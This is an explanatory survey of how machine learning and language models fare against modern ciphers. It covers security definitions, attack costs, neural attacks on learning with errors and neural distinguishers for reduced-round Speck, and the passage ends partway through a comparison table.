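# Measuring what machine learning can and cannot do against modern ciphers

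## What a cipher promises and what counts as breaking it

Cryptanalysis is the search for ways to defeat a cipher without having its key. Until recently a small community of specialists did nearly all of it, mostly by attacking weakened versions of the ciphers in use and publishing how far they got. Researchers now also use neural networks, which learn statistical patterns from a cipher's output, and language models, which can read a design, reason about it and write an attack program. To judge whether either can break the encryption that people rely on for messages, payments and software updates, we first need to decide what would count as evidence, because cryptographers call a cipher "broken" both when an attack has recovered its key and when an attack would require a calculation that no computer will ever finish.

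### Keys, ciphers and signatures

A key is a secret string of bits, while the algorithm that uses it is normally public. In symmetric encryption, the sender and receiver share the same key. They usually use a block cipher, which turns a block of fixed length into another block of the same length in a way determined by the key. The most widely used block cipher is AES, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) adopted after an open competition. NIST's specification, *Advanced Encryption Standard (AES)* (2001), sets the block length at 128 bits and the key length at 128, 192 or 256 bits.

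AES encrypts data by repeating a sequence of operations called a round. Each round replaces each byte using a fixed table, shifts the rows of a four-by-four array of bytes, mixes the columns and adds material derived from the key. One round gives almost no protection. AES-128 uses 10 rounds, and the versions with longer keys use 12 and 14. A cipher is at full strength when it has all the rounds and key sizes in its specification. Researchers use reduced-round versions, which have fewer rounds, to measure how much safety the omitted rounds add.

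Other symmetric algorithms do related jobs. A stream cipher such as ChaCha expands the key into a long random-looking sequence and combines it with the message. A hash function condenses a file of any size into a short fingerprint, and it fails if someone finds two files with the same fingerprint. Cryptographers call all these basic algorithms primitives.

Public-key encryption removes the need to share a secret in advance. Shoup (2004), in *Sequences of Games*, defines it as three algorithms: one generates a public key and a matching secret key, another encrypts with the public key, and the last decrypts with the secret key. In a digital signature, the owner of the secret key signs a message, and anyone with the public key can check the signature. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), a research post by Anthropic, the AI company that develops Claude, gives the example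 of browsers checking signatures to confirm that a website is authentic.

Such schemes rest on mathematical problems that seem hard, like factoring large numbers. A big enough quantum computer would solve the problems behind most signature schemes now in use, so NIST has been choosing post-quantum schemes that should resist one. ML-KEM and ML-DSA are already standards (Martin, 2026, *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*). Both rest on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. HAWK, another lattice scheme, is a candidate for a later signature standard.

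Public-key schemes need mathematical structure to link the public key to the secret key, and an attacker may find a shortcut in that structure. Designers of symmetric ciphers try to remove such structure. In *LLMs won't break symmetric crypto*, the cryptographer Jean-Philippe Aumasson (2026) describes the hash function BLAKE3 as little more than a long run of bit operations, additions and rotations, chosen so that each disrupts the regularities of the others. This lack of structure is one of his main reasons for expecting that language models won't break the established symmetric ciphers.

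### What an attack costs

Anyone can attack a cipher by trying every key. Two known pairs of plaintext (the message) and ciphertext (its encryption) are normally enough to identify the key, as Boneh and Shoup argue in *A Graduate Course in Applied Cryptography* (2016). The work in this exhaustive search grows in proportion to the number of keys, and an attacker who tries only a fraction of them succeeds with about that probability. A full search for a 128-bit key takes 2^128 trials, and an attack is interesting if it takes less work than that.

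Cryptanalysts measure what an attack requires in data, time and memory. Data is the number of plaintexts or ciphertexts that the attacker must collect. Time is the number of basic operations, often trial encryptions, and memory is the storage that the attack needs. The figures are written as powers of two, so adding one to the exponent doubles the figure, and adding ten multiplies it by about a thousand.

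| Operations | One machine | A million machines |
|---|---|---|
| 2^38 | under 5 minutes | a fraction of a millisecond |
| 2^64 | 585 years | 5 hours |
| 2^99 | 20 trillion years | 20 million years |
| 2^128 | about 10^22 years | about 10^16 years |

A well-funded attacker can therefore contemplate 2^64 operations. No budget reaches 2^99.

The amount of computation that counts as one "operation" varies in practice. For HAWK-256, a deliberately small version of HAWK, Anthropic put the work of recovering the key at 2^38 operations, where experts had expected 2^64. The attack took about three hours and 42 minutes on a 96-core server, according to SC Media's *AI model discovers cryptographic weaknesses in HAWK and AES* (2026). That is roughly 200,000 operations per core per second, so each operation must involve thousands of processor steps. At the same rate, 2^64 operations would have taken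 the server about 28,000 years.

Memory distorts comparisons more seriously. Aumasson (2019), in *Too Much Crypto*, objects that published estimates usually assume a lookup in a huge table takes no longer than simple arithmetic, when it is typically orders of magnitude slower. They also don't account for the fact that anyone able to build an astronomically large memory could build processors instead and run a faster exhaustive search.

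### What the attacker has to achieve

Cryptographers define a break using a security game, a formal contest between an attacker and a "challenger" who holds the secrets. The rules specify what the attacker may ask for and what counts as winning.

In Boneh and Shoup's game for block ciphers, the challenger hides one of two things in a black box: the cipher under a random key, or a permutation drawn at random from all the possible ones. The attacker submits blocks, sees the outputs, picks later blocks in the light of earlier answers, and finally outputs a 0 or a 1. The attacker's advantage is

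|Pr[output 1, given the cipher] − Pr[output 1, given a random permutation]|.

The cipher is secure if every efficient attacker has a negligible advantage. This is a demanding standard for AES-128, because its keys select at most 2^128 of about 2^(2^135) possible permutations, yet no efficient attacker should be able to tell that the box holds one of those few.

A distinguisher is a test that wins this game more often than chance. Key recovery, finding the secret key, is a much stronger result. Boneh and Shoup prove that anyone who can recover the key can predict the encryption of a fresh block, and that anyone who can predict it can tell the cipher from a random permutation. The converse does not hold, and some distinguishers never threaten anyone's data. When researchers found a distinguisher for 18 rounds of Keccak, the hash function that became SHA-3, its designers raised the number of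 rounds from 18 to 24. Aumasson thought it was clear by the end of the competition that 24 rounds left a very high security margin.

Most distinguishers for symmetric ciphers come from differential cryptanalysis. The analyst encrypts pairs of inputs that differ in a chosen way and looks for output differences that appear more often than they would by chance. Extra rounds weaken this bias, so attacks work first on versions of the cipher with fewer rounds. If a bias remains, it can also help the analyst recover the key, because they can use it to test guesses about part of the key separately from the rest.

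These games usually assume a chosen-plaintext setting, in which the attacker can have any input encrypted under the unknown key. This deliberately gives the attacker more power than an eavesdropper has, so a cipher that is secure in this setting is also secure against eavesdropping. For public-key encryption, Shoup gives a game in which the attacker submits two messages, receives the encryption of one and guesses which it was. Blind guessing wins half the time, so only the excess over one half counts. For signatures, the attacker instead tries to forge a valid signature on a message that the key's owner never signed.

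### Practical, theoretical and asymptotic attacks

A practical attack is one that existing computers can complete. Anthropic recalls that SIKE, a post-quantum candidate that had survived years of review, was broken by a practical attack that took an hour on a laptop. Anyone can check such a result by running the attack against a newly generated key.

A theoretical attack takes less work than the security level the designers claimed, but still too much to carry out. One such attack exists against the full-strength version of MISTY1, a block cipher that is an international standard. It takes 2^70 operations, which seems almost feasible, but the attacker must first collect the encryptions of all 2^64 possible blocks. An attacker who had collected them could already decrypt anything sent under the same key by looking it up.

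Aumasson proposes finer grades. He calls a cipher "analyzed" if exhaustive search is still faster than the attack, and "attacked" if the attack is faster but still infeasible, such as one needing 2^220 operations against a 256-bit key. A cipher is "wounded" if the attack needs about 2^100 operations, where improvements might matter, and "broken" at about 2^80 or below. Only the last two grades could justify changing the algorithm. Other cryptographers are more cautious. In 2007 Daniel J. Bernstein predicted that the field would come to see even 128-bit keys as uncomfortably risky. There is historical evidence for both views. Researchers published a theoretical collision attack on the hash function SHA-1 in 2005, and in 2017 a refined version produced a real collision with close to the estimated amount of computation. Two decades of work on AES have brought no comparable change.

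Asymptotic results describe how attacks scale as a security parameter (roughly, the key length) tends to infinity. In the formal definitions that Shoup sets out, an "efficient" attacker runs in time bounded by a polynomial in that parameter, and a "negligible" advantage shrinks faster than the inverse of any polynomial. An attack can improve the rate of growth and still be impractical at every key size in use. The quantum attack on ML-KEM and ML-DSA that Anthropic published in November 2026 has a theoretical advantage, but according to Martin, running it would take more operations than the universe has atoms. The HAWK attack, by contrast, still takes exponential time, so it is not efficient by the asymptotic definition, but it recovers keys from the smallest version of HAWK in an afternoon.

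### Five places where a system can fail

A primitive is used as part of a larger system, and each layer of that system can fail independently. The layer directly above the primitive is the scheme. AES encrypts one block, but a message has many, and encrypting each by itself would reveal which blocks are equal. NIST therefore requires an approved "mode of operation", a rule for chaining or varying the blocks. A bad mode can leak messages even when AES itself is sound.

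An implementation bug is an error in a system's code that is absent from its design. Boneh and Shoup warn that a single such error can undo the most secure system and that no amount of unit testing will reveal the weakness. Aumasson mentions one example, ROCA, a flaw in the key-generation routine of Infineon chips, which produced RSA keys that outsiders could work out.

Devices can leak information even when they run correct code. A side channel is information that escapes during the computation, for instance through power use or timing. The ordinary security game treats the cipher as a black box, so it doesn't cover side channels. Finally, the protocol governs who sends what to whom and how each side reacts to errors. Some web servers using SSL revealed whether a tampered message had decrypted to something well-formed, and attackers could use those reactions to read traffic without breaking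 the cipher.

A result about one layer is therefore weak evidence about the others. The main exception is a practical break of a primitive, which *CryptanalysisBench* (Fluri, Shafran and colleagues, 2026) stresses would endanger every system built on it at once. A bug in one library leaves the cipher intact, and programmers can fix it with an update. An attack on a reduced-round version does not break the full primitive.

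### The human record before 2026

For the hardest tasks in their benchmark of language models, Fluri and colleagues collected the best published attacks on reduced-round ciphers that still take too much computation to run. Six of them appear below, alongside the computation needed for exhaustive search. In names such as Speck-32/64, the first number is the block size and the second the key size.

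| Cipher | Rounds attacked / total | Data | Time | Memory | Exhaustive search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AES-128 | 7 / 10 | 2^97 | 2^99 | 2^98 | 2^128 |
| ChaCha | 7 / 20 | 2^127.7 | 2^148.2 | not given | 2^256 |
| Present-80 | 29 / 31 | 2^63.93 | 2^78.87 | 2^71 | 2^80 |
| Simon-32/64 | 23 / 32 | 2^31.19 | 2^61.84 | not given | 2^64 |
| Speck-32/64 | 14 / 22 | 2^30.26 | 2^60.58 | 2^36 | 2^64 |
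| Skinny-64/64 | 17 / 32 | 2^59.5 | 2^61.8 | 2^49.6 | 2^64 |

A cipher's security margin is the number of rounds in its specification beyond those that attacks have reached. Present's margin is only two rounds, but the attack that gets this far is only about twice as fast as exhaustive search and needs the encryptions of some 95% of all possible blocks. The versions of Simon, Speck and Skinny used here are small enough that a million fast machines could try every key in hours, so for them the round count is more informative than the attack time.

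The AES attack is weaker than its figures suggest. By Aumasson's reasoning about hardware, about 540 million processors sharing an exhaustive search would finish in the time one processor takes for 2^99 trials, without the 2^98 units of memory the attack needs. He argues that the security margins of AES and ChaCha are too wide and waste computation, and he would run nine rounds of AES-128 and eight of ChaCha.

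The entries also depend on the setting. For ChaCha, an attack that needs more resources reaches seven and a half rounds. For Skinny, *Neural-Inspired Advances in Integral Cryptanalysis* (2025) describes an 18-round attack by Hosein and colleagues. That attack applies to a variant with a 60-bit key and assumes the attacker can choose an additional input called a tweak.

The number of operations an attack needs rises steeply with each round. The best attacks on AES take about 2^40 operations for six rounds, up from 2^16 for five, and 2^100 for seven. On the machine that does a billion operations a second, the six-round attack would take about twenty minutes and the seven-round attack trillions of years. For a fixed number of rounds, attacks improved quickly at first and then slowly. The designers' own 1998 attack on six rounds took 2^72 operations. Other researchers had reduced that to 2^44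 by 2000, but the next 24 years brought only another factor of 16. The attack that Anthropic's model found in 2026 is also on seven rounds, but it builds on earlier work that needs 2^105 chosen plaintexts, so its speed-up does not apply directly to the AES row above. Published attacks also don't show how much effort has gone into breaking these ciphers, because most attempts failed and, as Aumasson points out, failed attempts mostly go unpublished.

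## What learning theory predicts, and the tests on learning with errors

A neural network learns a function from examples of its inputs and outputs, and an attacker can often collect many such examples from a cipher. A good cipher should defeat any such network, because the definition of security rules out successful learning. Fluri and colleagues trace research on this connection back to the 1980s. Theorists at the time mostly used it in the other direction, assuming that secure ciphers exist and showing that some functions must then be impossible to learn.

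### Why a secure cipher is hard to learn

A pseudorandom function meets the same standard as a secure block cipher, except that it is compared with a random function instead of a random permutation. Under a given key, AES never gives two inputs the same output, whereas a random function sometimes does, but an attacker would need about 2^64 blocks to notice the difference. Cryptographers expect AES to be indistinguishable from a random function to an attacker with fewer blocks.

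Boneh and Shoup prove that predicting a cipher's output is enough to distinguish the cipher from a random function, and their proof also covers learning programs. Suppose a program studies input-output pairs from the black box and then predicts one bit of the output for a new input. If the box holds the cipher, the prediction is right with probability 1/2 + e. If it holds a random function, the earlier pairs carry no information about the new output, so the prediction is right with probability exactly 1/2. Checking the prediction gives a distinguisher with advantage e that takes hardly any longer to run than the learner. If the cipher is pseudorandom, e must be negligible for every efficient learner, whatever its architecture or training method.

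Leslie Valiant drew this conclusion in *A Theory of the Learnable* (1984), which treated learning as a computational problem. Valiant's learner receives examples of an unknown function and must find, in polynomial time and with high probability, a rule that is right on nearly all new examples. No such learner can learn a cipher that resists chosen-plaintext attack, although anyone with the key can compute the cipher quickly.

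Functions simpler than ciphers can also be hard to learn, as Michael Kearns and Valiant showed in *Cryptographic Limitations on Learning Boolean Formulae and Finite Automata* (1989). They expressed the decryption step of schemes such as RSA as a fairly simple formula with the secret key built in. Anyone can make training examples for this formula by encrypting messages with the public key, so a program that learned to predict its output even slightly better than guessing would break the scheme.

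Ronald Rivest's *Cryptography and Machine Learning* (1991) describes how cryptanalysis corresponds to machine learning. The key corresponds to the unknown function, known plaintexts to random examples, and chosen plaintexts to questions the learner picks. The goals differ somewhat, since a cryptanalyst usually wants the exact key and a learner will settle for a good approximation. Michael Kharitonov's *Cryptographic Hardness of Distribution-Specific Learning* (1993) shows that if factoring is hard, certain shallow circuits are unlearnable even when the inputs are uniformly random and the learner may choose its own questions.

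### How many examples a bias costs

A cipher might still have a small statistical flaw, and the number of samples needed to see it depends on the size of the flaw. Take a test that answers "yes" half the time on random data and with probability 1/2 + e on the cipher's output. After N samples, the cipher will have produced about eN more yeses than random data would. Chance alone shifts the count by about √N/2, which is its standard deviation. The excess reaches two standard deviations when eN = √N, so the attacker needs about

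N = 1/e²

samples. With a bias of 1 percent, 10,000 samples give about 5,100 yeses where random data gives 5,000, plus or minus 50.

| Bias e | Samples needed | What that means for a cipher with 16-byte blocks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 10,000 | 160 kilobytes of data |
| 2^-20 (about one in a million) | 2^40, or 1.1 trillion | 18 terabytes, and 18 minutes at a billion samples a second |
| 2^-64 | 2^128 | every block that AES can encrypt, and as much work as trying every 128-bit key |

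A large organization could therefore exploit a bias of 2^-20, but nobody could exploit one of 2^-64. Neural distinguishers succeed on reduced-round ciphers because using too few rounds leaves much larger biases.

The rule applies to events that are common in random data. Rare events take less data to detect. If a weakened cipher produces some output difference once in 2^20 tries, and a random permutation would produce it once in 2^128, a few times 2^20 pairs are enough, because two or three occurrences distinguish the two.

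The calculation also assumes that the attacker knows which bias to look for. If the attacker must choose among M possible patterns, the number of samples needed grows only by a factor of about the logarithm of M, but finding the right pattern can take an enormous amount of computation. An attacker may therefore have enough data to determine a key but no feasible way to recover it.

### Where the argument stops

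No one has proved that pseudorandom functions exist, and a proof would also show that P differs from NP, a central open problem in computer science. The evidence that AES behaves like a pseudorandom function is the record of failed attacks on it. The argument shows that anyone who could learn AES could break it, but it can't rule out that someone will. Because the theory is asymptotic, it doesn't give the amount of computation that the most efficient attack on a 128-bit key would need.

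The most important limit for language models concerns where the learner gets its information. For example, a function might take 128 input bits and output whether an odd number of the bits in a secret subset are 1. If the subset is large, the output shows no correlation with any small group of input bits, so a program that looks for such correlations in random examples finds nothing. Someone who has read the function's description can treat each example as a linear equation and solve for the secret with little more than 128 examples. The formal definition of a pseudorandom function does cover attackers who know the design, since it includes every efficient algorithm. But a network's failure to learn from a cipher's outputs is very little evidence about whether an efficient attack exists, or whether a system that reads the specification and reasons about it could find one.

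### A learning problem that encrypts messages

Learning with errors (LWE) is similar to this example, but it uses numbers modulo q instead of bits and adds a small random error to each equation. The error makes the problem hard. The secret s is a list of n numbers. Each sample consists of a random list a and the number b = a·s + e modulo q, where a·s is the sum of the entry-by-entry products of the two lists and e is now the error.

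Take n = 3, q = 17 and the secret (1, 0, 1). Three samples might be:

| a | a·s modulo 17 | Error | b |
|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 12, 9) | 14 | +1 | 15 |
| (11, 3, 13) | 7 | −1 | 6 |
| (2, 16, 8) | 10 | 0 | 10 |

The attacker sees only the first and last columns. Checking a guess is easy, because the right secret leaves differences of only 1, −1 and 0 between b and a·s, while the wrong guess (1, 1, 0) leaves −2, −8 and −8. Finding the secret without trying every candidate is hard. School algebra would find it if there were no errors, but each step of the algebra also multiplies and adds the errors, until they cover the whole range from 0 to 16 and hide the answer.

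Oded Regev introduced learning with errors (LWE) in 2005 and showed that, for suitable parameters, solving it is at least as hard as solving certain lattice problems with a quantum computer. Kyber, the design behind the ML-KEM standard, uses a more compact variant called module-LWE. *Benchmarking Attacks on Learning with Errors* (Wenger, Saxena and colleagues, 2024) gives Kyber's parameters as q = 3,329 and a secret made of two, three or four blocks of 256 small numbers. LWE also underlies homomorphic encryption, which lets a server compute on data it can't read.

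### Training transformers on LWE

In *SALSA*, the first direct test, Wenger, Chen and colleagues (2022) trained transformers, the kind of network behind language models, to predict b from a for one fixed secret. A network that does this better than chance must have learned something about the secret. To recover it, they changed one entry of a and looked at whether the prediction changed, since the true answer changes only if the matching entry of the secret is nonzero. They then checked the resulting guess at the secret against real samples, as in the small example above.

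The networks struggled with the arithmetic even without any errors. With a single number a, the network learned to multiply by the secret, but it needed 10 to 50 times as many examples as there are possible inputs. With two numbers, it succeeded only for small moduli. With three or more, every model failed when the secret could be any list of numbers, although algebra solves that problem from about as many equations as there are unknowns.

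Secrets made of zeros and ones were easier to recover, particularly sparse secrets, in which nearly all entries are zero. The network often didn't need to be fully trained. A random guess falls within a tenth of the modulus of the right answer 20 percent of the time, and one of the two extraction methods could start working once the network came that close 30 percent of the time. With q = 251, Wenger and colleagues recovered secrets with three ones in dimensions up to 128. The largest case took about five million samples and 46 hours on two GPUs. At dimension 50, going from three ones to four raised both the time and the number of samples about tenfold.

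These figures are poor by ordinary standards. There are only 341,376 ways to place three ones among 128 positions, so the network used more samples than there were possible secrets. An attacker targeting the smallest version of Kyber would have 768 samples. The experiment still showed that a transformer could extract an LWE secret from noisy data. Wenger and colleagues did not claim a speed advantage or an attack on a real system.

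They also tested a possible explanation for the difficulty. When a secret has many ones, the sum a·s passes the modulus several times, and the network has to learn how often it wraps around. At dimension 50, restricting the entries of a to smaller numbers let the attack recover secrets with up to 30 percent ones, compared with 8 percent without the restriction.

Later versions achieved a similar effect with lattice reduction, the standard tool of conventional attacks, which combines samples so that most entries of *a* become small but the errors grow. The 2023 version, PICANTE, made millions of training examples from only 4n samples, a realistic number for an eavesdropper. It recovered secrets with 60 ones in dimension 350. *SALSA VERDE*, by Li, Wenger and colleagues, extended the attack to dimension 512 and to secrets that include −1 or other small numbers. Much of the progress thus came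 from applying lattice reduction to the data before training.

### Comparison with conventional attacks

Lattice reduction leaves some columns of the data untouched. In *The cool and the cruel* (2024), Nolte, Malhou and colleagues called the entries of the secret that correspond to those columns "cruel" and the others "cool". Their attack needs no neural network. It tries every possibility for the cruel entries and then recovers the cool ones with simple statistics.

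In a 2024 benchmark, Wenger and colleagues ran Cool and Cruel, SALSA and the primal attack, a standard lattice attack, on the same randomly generated secrets. A fourth method only distinguished LWE samples from random data. They kept the dimension and modulus of the smallest Kyber version but made the secrets extremely sparse. SALSA recovered a secret with nine nonzero entries in one of ten attempts. Cool and Cruel recovered secrets with eleven in two of ten. The primal attack recovered nothing in more than 1,100 hours. Machine learning therefore seemed to have overtaken at least one conventional method.

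Karenin, Kirshanova and colleagues (2025), in *Cool + Cruel = Dual, and New Benchmarks for Sparse LWE*, disputed the comparison. When nearly all entries of a secret are zero, an attacker can guess a group of entries that are all zero, delete the matching columns and solve a much smaller lattice problem. If the guess is wrong, the attacker can simply try again. The benchmark had left out this variant of the primal attack, which dates from 2001. On one machine, with the same secrets in dimension 128 and a 50-bit modulus, the variant solved all ten instances, while the Cool and Cruel attack solved eight.

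On the Kyber-like problem, Karenin and colleagues used a related method that checks many guesses at once on a GPU.

| Attack | Nonzero entries | Success | CPU core-hours | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SALSA | 9 | 1 of 10 | about 90,000 | about 2,000 |
| Cool and Cruel | 11 | 2 of 10 | about 4,500 | about 26 |
| Improved primal attack | 11 | 5 of 6 | at most 523 | 6 |

The result in the last row comes from a newer GPU and faster lattice-reduction software, so the ratios overstate the difference between the methods. Even so, the conventional attack solved a harder problem with under 1 percent of SALSA's resources. In *Accelerating the Primal Hybrid Attack against Sparse LWE using GPUs*, Pulles and Vié (2025) also report that the conventional attack beats Cool and Cruel on almost all the benchmark instances.

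Karenin and colleagues also proved that Cool and Cruel is a form of the dual attack, which Martin Albrecht published in 2017. That attack looks for combinations of samples in which most of the secret's influence nearly vanishes, then tests whether what remains looks like small errors. SALSA trains on the same kind of combinations, and its network seems to act as the statistical test. They describe SALSA as a "black box dual attack". If they are right, the network learned a less efficient version of a known method.

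The benchmark also showed that faulty test data can easily mislead. With a poor random number generator, Wenger and colleagues could recover secrets with many more nonzero entries, which would have looked like a stronger attack had they not noticed the cause. In the Darmstadt LWE Challenge, a public set of test problems, an error in generating the data had made some problems unsolvable, so failures to solve them were not evidence of security.

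### The follow-ups of 2025 and 2026

Training data was the next bottleneck. *TAPAS* (Saxena, Alfarano and colleagues, 2025) provides five datasets of 40 to 400 million preprocessed samples, so that AI researchers can work on the problem without running lattice reduction themselves.

The benchmark had found that SALSA only recovered secrets with three or fewer nonzero entries in the cruel region, which looked like a basic limit on what the networks could learn. Alfarano, Saxena and colleagues (2026), in *Improving ML Attacks on LWE with Data Repetition and Stepwise Regression*, raised the maximum to eight. They used more data, showed the network the same examples many times, and improved the recovery of the remaining entries, but found that bigger networks made no difference.

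| Dimension | Modulus | Nonzero entries, earlier SALSA versions | Cool and Cruel | 2026 version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 12 bits | 8 | 12 | 14 |
| 256 | 20 bits | 33 | not given | 70 |
| 512 | 28 bits | not given | 12 | 12 |
| 512 | 41 bits | 63 | 60 | 75 |

These are the largest numbers of ones in recovered binary secrets, each the best result from 80 trained models. A single success can be luck, because an occasional secret has few ones in the cruel region. Alfarano and colleagues therefore estimated how often the attack would work on a random secret. At dimension 256 with a 20-bit modulus and 33 ones, the estimated rate rose from 33 to 98 percent. With 70 ones, it was 38 percent.

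Repetition mattered because new data takes a lot of computing time to produce. Producing 400 million samples for that setting took about 40 million CPU hours, or some 4,600 years on one processor core. Four million samples shown 50 times worked almost as well, recovering a secret with 65 ones. The team also fitted a scaling law to the number of guesses the attack needs. When each example appeared once, doubling the training data cut the guesses by a factor of about 1.6. With 50 repetitions, doubling the total amount of training cut them by a factor of almost 4. The law was fitted to one secret in one setting, so it gives little basis for predicting results at the sizes used in practice.

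For several years the networks failed beyond three cruel entries, until a change in the training recipe got them past that point, so a null result may not reflect a lasting limit. The improvement does not settle whether the networks beat conventional attacks. Alfarano and colleagues write that their method outperforms strategies without machine learning when given comparable resources, but they compare it with Cool and Cruel, which the improved primal attack had already beaten on other instances.

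### How far the tests are from standardized encryption

The smallest Kyber version draws each of its 512 secret entries from a distribution that gives zero about 31 percent of the time. A typical secret therefore has around 350 nonzero entries.

| Setting | Length of secret | Modulus | Nonzero entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| SALSA, 2022 | 128 | 8 bits | 3 |
| SALSA on Kyber-like problems, 2024 | 512 | 12 bits | 9 |
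| SALSA, 2026 | 256 | 12 bits | 14 |
| SALSA, 2026 | 512 | 41 bits | 75 |
| Smallest Kyber version | 512 | 12 bits | about 350 |
| HEAAN (homomorphic encryption) | 32,768 | 628 bits | 64 |

Wenger and colleagues could match Kyber's length and modulus in the 2024 test only because they chose secrets that Kyber would practically never produce. The chance that a real key has eleven or fewer nonzero entries is about 2^-773. The result with 75 nonzero entries is no closer to Kyber, since a larger modulus makes LWE easier at the same length. Guidelines for homomorphic encryption limit the modulus to 26 bits for secrets of length 1,024 with entries of −1, 0 and 1. The 2026 experiment used a 41-bit modulus at length 512.

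Homomorphic encryption is the more relevant target, because some of its schemes use sparse secrets to save computation. HEAAN's secrets have 64 nonzero entries. SALSA has recovered secrets with more, but HEAAN's are 64 times as long as the one in that experiment. Other designers have proposed as few as 22 or 24 nonzero entries in large dimensions. Karenin and colleagues conclude that the benchmark problems come close to such designs but do not threaten any existing scheme. Their improved primal attack is currently a better guide than the neural attack to how sparse a secret can safely be.

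## Neural networks trained on ciphers with fewer rounds

On learning with errors, neural networks seem to have relearned a known attack less efficiently. They have done better against block ciphers, though almost always small ones with most of their rounds removed. In *Using AI for Block Cipher Cryptanalysis* (2019), Aron Gohr, then at Germany's federal office for information security, described a network that beat a very strong conventional test on a modern block cipher, and an attack about 200 times faster than the previous record. These results contrast with a judgement he recalled from the security expert Bruce Schneier, that neural networks do not work well in "the high-entropy, seemingly random world of cryptography".

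### Following a difference through the cipher

Gohr targeted Speck32/64, the smallest member of a cipher family that the US National Security Agency published in 2013. It has a 32-bit block, a 64-bit key and 22 rounds. Each round works on two 16-bit words. It rotates the left word by seven places, adds the right word to it modulo 2^16, and combines the sum with a 16-bit subkey by XOR, which gives a 1 wherever two bits differ. It then rotates the right word by two places and XORs the new left word into it.

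Gohr built on differential cryptanalysis. In each pair of plaintexts, the second is the first with one particular bit flipped, and both are encrypted under the same key. The difference between two states is their XOR. The subkey doesn't affect this difference, because both states receive the same subkey and it cancels. Rotation only moves the difference. Only the addition makes the outcome uncertain, because a changed bit may or may not cause a carry into the next position.

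Flipping the bit that Gohr chose always produces the same difference after one round, because the rotation moves the flipped bit to the top of the word, where any carry drops off the end. In the second round, a changed bit lands in the middle of the word. Half the time there is no extra carry, a quarter of the time the carry changes one more bit, an eighth of the time two more, and so on, which gives eight possible differences. Each of these branches again in the third round. After five rounds, the most likely single path has a probability of only 2^-13, but many paths lead to the same output differences, and some differences remain much more common than others.

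Because the block has only 32 bits, Gohr could estimate the probability of every output difference for the chosen input difference and store the results in a table. He made the usual simplifying assumption that the rounds act independently. An analyst classifies a new ciphertext pair by looking up its difference and calling the pair "real" if that difference is likelier under Speck than under random data. Such a table is a demanding standard for a network, but nobody could store one for a cipher with 64-bit or 128-bit blocks.

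### Gohr's experiment

The training set contained ten million ciphertext pairs. About half came from two plaintexts with the fixed difference and were labeled 1. The rest came from random plaintexts and were labeled 0. Each pair was encrypted under its own random key, so the network could not succeed by memorizing a key.

The network received two ciphertexts, 64 bits in total, arranged as four 16-bit words. Its first layer combined the bits at the same position in the four words, and up to ten further blocks combined neighbouring positions. The last layers produced a score between 0 and 1, and a score of 0.5 or more counted as "real". The design came from image recognition and was small, with about 100,000 adjustable numbers. Gohr measured the network's accuracy on fresh sets of a million examples.

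| Rounds (of 22) | Difference table | Network | Network given only differences | Network, real against masked pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 91.1% | 92.9% | 90.6% | 70.7% |
| 6 | 75.8% | 78.8% | 75.4% | 60.6% |
| 7 | 59.1% | 61.6% | 58.3% | 55.1% |
| 8 | 51.2% | 51.4% | not given | 50.7% |

Guessing would score 50 percent. For five to seven rounds, the network became more accurate than the table after a few minutes of training on one graphics card. At eight rounds ordinary training failed, and Gohr had to start the network on an easier version of the task and then use about a hundred times as much data. Even then, the network beat the table by only 0.2 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 0.1. It classified 51.9 percent of real pairs and 49.2 percent of random pairs as real, so an attacker would need about 1,400 pairs to be reasonably sure of detecting the difference.

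The two right-hand columns show that the network's lead came from information beyond the difference between the two ciphertexts. The table uses only that difference, whereas the network received the ciphertexts themselves. In *A Deeper Look at Machine Learning-Based Cryptanalysis* (2021), Benamira, Gerault and colleagues trained new networks on the differences alone, and these did slightly worse than the table. Gohr had already tested the point by XORing the same random value onto both ciphertexts of a real pair, which leaves the difference unchanged and hides everything else about the pair. A network that relied only on differences could not have told masked pairs from unmasked ones, but Gohr's did so at every round count, without any retraining.

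### From a distinguisher to a key

A distinguisher for seven rounds can help recover a key from a version of the cipher with more rounds. The attacker guesses the subkey of the last round, undoes that round, and checks whether the result looks like seven-round output. Gohr compared the network with the difference table in such an attack on nine rounds, using 64 plaintext pairs and 1,000 trials. The network was only modestly more accurate on single pairs, but its advantage became large when the attack combined many scores. The right subkey ranked first in 36 percent of trials with the network and 13 percent with the table. On average, 52 wrong subkeys scored higher than the right one with the network, compared with 264 with the table.

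Gohr reached 11 rounds by placing two rounds of conventional differential cryptanalysis in front of the network. Few plaintext pairs develop the right difference over those two rounds. When one does, the attacker can make more like it by flipping "neutral bits", which are plaintext bits that don't affect whether the pair develops that difference. The attacker then adds up the network's scores for the whole group, which makes a weak signal strong enough to use.

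Gohr's method of searching for the subkey was also new. When only one round of Speck is undone with a wrong subkey, the network's average score depends on which bits of the guess are wrong. A wrong guess therefore reveals something about the right subkey, although cryptanalysts often assume it doesn't. Gohr measured this dependence beforehand and used it to choose the next guesses, which cut the number of trial decryptions by a factor of millions.

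The 11-round attack took 15 minutes on average on one thread of a desktop processor. Gohr estimated this as equivalent to about 2^38 Speck encryptions, compared with 2^46 for the best earlier attack, by Itai Dinur, which used about as much data. The 2^38 figure depends on the hardware and the code because Gohr converted the running time at a rate of 2^28 encryptions per second. *Enhancing Differential-Neural Cryptanalysis* (Bao, Guo and colleagues, 2022) reports that Gohr's attack succeeds 52 percent of the time. The attack covers half of Speck's rounds, fewer than the 14 that Dinur's method already covered. Gohr also stressed how much human work was involved in using manual cryptanalysis to define the learning task, shape the attack and extend the network's reach.

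### What the network had learned

Specialists had studied Speck for six years, so the network's extra signal might have been a kind of weakness they did not know about. Benamira and colleagues looked for it by collecting the five-round pairs that scored above 0.9 and using the known keys to undo one or two rounds. Two rounds back, 12 of the 32 bits in the differences nearly always had particular values. Carries from the additions seldom reach these positions. About 88 percent of pairs with the chosen input difference matched this pattern after three rounds, compared with one in 4,096 random differences. When Benamira and colleagues encrypted matching pairs for two more rounds, the network accepted 99.3 percent of them.

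They then built a distinguisher without a neural network. It uses a table of the probabilities of differences after one fewer round, estimated from ten million pairs, the same amount of data the network had. For each ciphertext pair, it undoes the last round under all 4,096 values of the relevant subkey bits, looks up each resulting difference in the table and averages the probabilities.

| Rounds | Full difference table | Network | Distinguisher without a network |
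|---|---|---|---|
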